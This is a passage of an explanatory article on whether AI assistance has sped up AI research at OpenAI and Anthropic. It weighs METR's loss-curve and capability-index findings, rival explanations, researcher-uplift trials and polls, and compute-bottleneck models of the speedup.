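The size of the change is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a ratio of about 4 to about 10, depending on how the trend is fitted. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small, and that the company may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. GPT-4o used a larger set of tokens than GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the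 newer models look worse than they were and could hide some of the progress made before 2026, but it would not explain why the loss then fell so quickly.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared.

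In the same article, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that were the best available at the time, and outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. This agrees with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because compute used for experiments doesn't count towards the final training run, so a company can train fairly small models and still be short of compute for testing ideas.

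### Why capability scores show no such break

METR finds no break in the trend of either the ECI or its own capability index in early 2026. If models had suddenly become much better at prediction, we might expect their scores on other tests to have risen faster too.

According to Techkoll's summary, three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December. A model's score depends both on how well the underlying network predicts text and on how well the finished model uses the text it writes while working on a problem. A model that can check a calculation, notice a mistake and try another method benefits more from each extra page it writes. Both indexes let models write as much as is useful, so improving this skill raises the scores even if the loss stays the same.

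OpenAI's o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on the capability index, compared with GPT-4o's 127 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also greatly improved capabilities and left the loss almost unchanged.

On this account, OpenAI's progress before 2026 came mainly from better use of written reasoning, and since then more of it has come from pretraining. The scores could rise steadily because one source of progress took over from the other. The three researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than METR's full reports.

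If they are right, neither measure alone can show whether research has hit a bottleneck. The whole system kept improving from 2023 to 2025 through one module, even though a flat loss curve made another look stalled. Likewise, an index could hold steady in 2026 while one part speeds up and another slows down.

### Explanations that need little help from AI

Even if progress has accelerated, AI may not be the cause. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that most of the break in OpenAI's loss can be explained from public information. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. This period ended with a model known internally as Spud, which dates from about March 2026, close to the break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then scale up several times in quick succession,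 using two years of ordinary human research and the compute that had built up.

gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. The numbers look less dramatic if one accepts it. Taking the two years before the break together with the nine months after it, the fitted loss fell by about 0.06 a year, well short of 0.156. Anthropic's curve gives some support too. Anthropic had kept improving its pretraining, so it had no similar backlog to release, and its break is less clear.

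*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of LessWrong posts, offers another cause for the acceleration at Anthropic, which a backlog at OpenAI can't explain. The leading ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI also dates an acceleration to that time, and lists three changes that happened together: more reinforcement learning, more compute used for each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. nostalgebraist points out that only OpenAI's models sped up then. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025, when they also began to improve about twice as fast.

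So each company sped up once, by about the same factor, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. In 2024, nobody credited coding agents with the speedup, because the agents were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup couldn't be the same effect of reinforcement learning, about a year later.

This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break, so the argument also requires that the company greatly scaled up its reinforcement learning later that year. METR, which had internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

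Together, the two explanations could account for much of the public data on both companies without a large contribution from AI. If they are right, the pace should eventually stop rising, because a backlog runs out and a company can adopt a new training method only once. If AI assistance is the cause, as in METR's account, the pace should keep rising as the companies use better models in their research. A few more quarters of data would help to distinguish these explanations, as long as the benchmarks can still measure progress. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve most of the tasks.

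### From single tasks to overall progress

Amdahl's law predicts that speedups shrink as the scope widens from single tasks to a whole research programme. The evidence can be arranged in that order, although the measurements vary a lot in quality.

Randomised trials give the most reliable figures for single tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one from early 2025, in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI allowed on randomly chosen tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, though the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

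That result is out of date because the models have improved a lot since then. When METR repeated the trial later in 2025, programmers from the first round finished about 18 per cent sooner with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent sooner to 9 per cent later. The estimated speedup was probably too low, because many people had become unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would help most.

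Newer experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for further training an AI model. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. Since the comparison is with an older model, the gain over working without AI is presumably larger. The task suits AI well because participants can measure the running time after every change.

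Most figures on how much a person gets done overall come from the AI companies. Anthropic reports in *When AI Builds Itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This output was level for the company's first four years, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

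Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, the same figure implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A simple case gives a similar answer. If coding was a third of a researcher's work and σ between coding and everything else is 1, eight times as much code multiplies total output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If coding was a quarter of the work, output is multiplied by 1.7.

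Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure when asked how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average was about 12 times in informal emoji polls in October 2026. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It had already criticised an earlier staff survey by the company for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and had found a missing reply counted as a "no" (METR, 2026). The 2025 trial, in which people thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, is another reason for caution.

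| Level | Measure | Speedup | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | METR's pilot with Fable 5 | 1.8 times | the same task with Opus 4.6 |
| A person's own work | Anthropic staff polls | about 12 times | not stated |
| A person's output | Code merged per engineer | 8 times | 2024 |
| The company's progress | METR's estimate from the capability index | 1.9 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

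AI seems to speed up overall progress less than individual work, as the law predicts. Suppose AI makes part of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If the whole process then goes twice as fast, that part must originally have taken about 55 per cent of the time. Making it infinitely fast would raise the overall speedup only to 2.2 times. If that part is actually only 4 times as fast, the same doubling means it originally took two-thirds of the time, and the overall speedup cannot exceed 3 times.

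Even when a researcher can now set up an experiment in an afternoon, they still have to wait for the training run, and someone still has to decide what to try next. The models' weak results in METR's tests of judgement suggest that AI helps much less with that decision than with setting up experiments.

The gap between 12 and 2 may have other causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. They are doing a larger job, as Gustafson described, and the extra experiments are probably less promising on average than the ones they would have run anyway. Ideas also get harder to find, so a company could do much more research and see a smaller increase in its rate of progress even if no single step held it back.

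### What a twofold speedup can show about compute

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what the assessment implies for the feedback loop in which AI improves itself. He divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The bottleneck argument applies most directly to the second stage, where a shortage of compute for experiments could make extra labour useless.

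Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while the growth of training compute did not speed up, and METR guesses that the doubling was mostly because of AI. Davidson concludes that this counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But it doesn't test the milder view that compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible.

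A calculation using the model from Davidson's earlier work, in which labour and compute start with equal weight, shows why. We assume that the rate of progress is proportional to research effort and that compute stays on its old trend.

| σ | Highest possible speedup | Labour needed to double the pace | Speedup with 12 times the labour | Speedup with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | unlimited | 1.8 | 2.0 |
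| 0.67 | 4 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 4.5 times | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | no limit | 4 times | 3.5 | 10 |

Distinguishing a ceiling of 4 from no ceiling requires knowing whether AI has multiplied research labour by 5.8 or by 4, but the available estimates range from about 2 to 12. Even if the multiplier were exactly 12, most values of σ would give speedups between 1.3 and 3, a range that would not have surprised METR. The data mainly rule out values of σ close to zero, and only if AI, rather than hiring or a new training method, caused most of the acceleration.

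Davidson makes only a small change to the second stage for this reason, but a larger one to the first. The capability index rose by about two years' worth of earlier progress, and METR's report suggests that research labour grew far more than Davidson would have expected from that rise. Unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster, people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that each unit of research effort produced more progress than they had thought, which strengthens the third stage. Davidson regards the overall record as evidence that AI progress will accelerate, but says either outcome is still possible.

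The need for large training runs is a possible bottleneck that has hardly been tested. Some algorithms, like the transformer, show their full advantage only in such runs, and Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the period METR studied. We therefore can't tell from the record how fast research would go if that growth stopped, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without it. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, which Davidson counts as slight evidence against this worry.

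The differences between the rows become large at a hundred times the labour, but companies may struggle to pay for that much. dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that AI use by its researchers at the 90th percentile of spending doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day each. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable unless the models can generate much less text. AIs doing research also run on much the same chips as experiments, so a company that buys more of their labour may have less compute left to test the ideas that labour produces.
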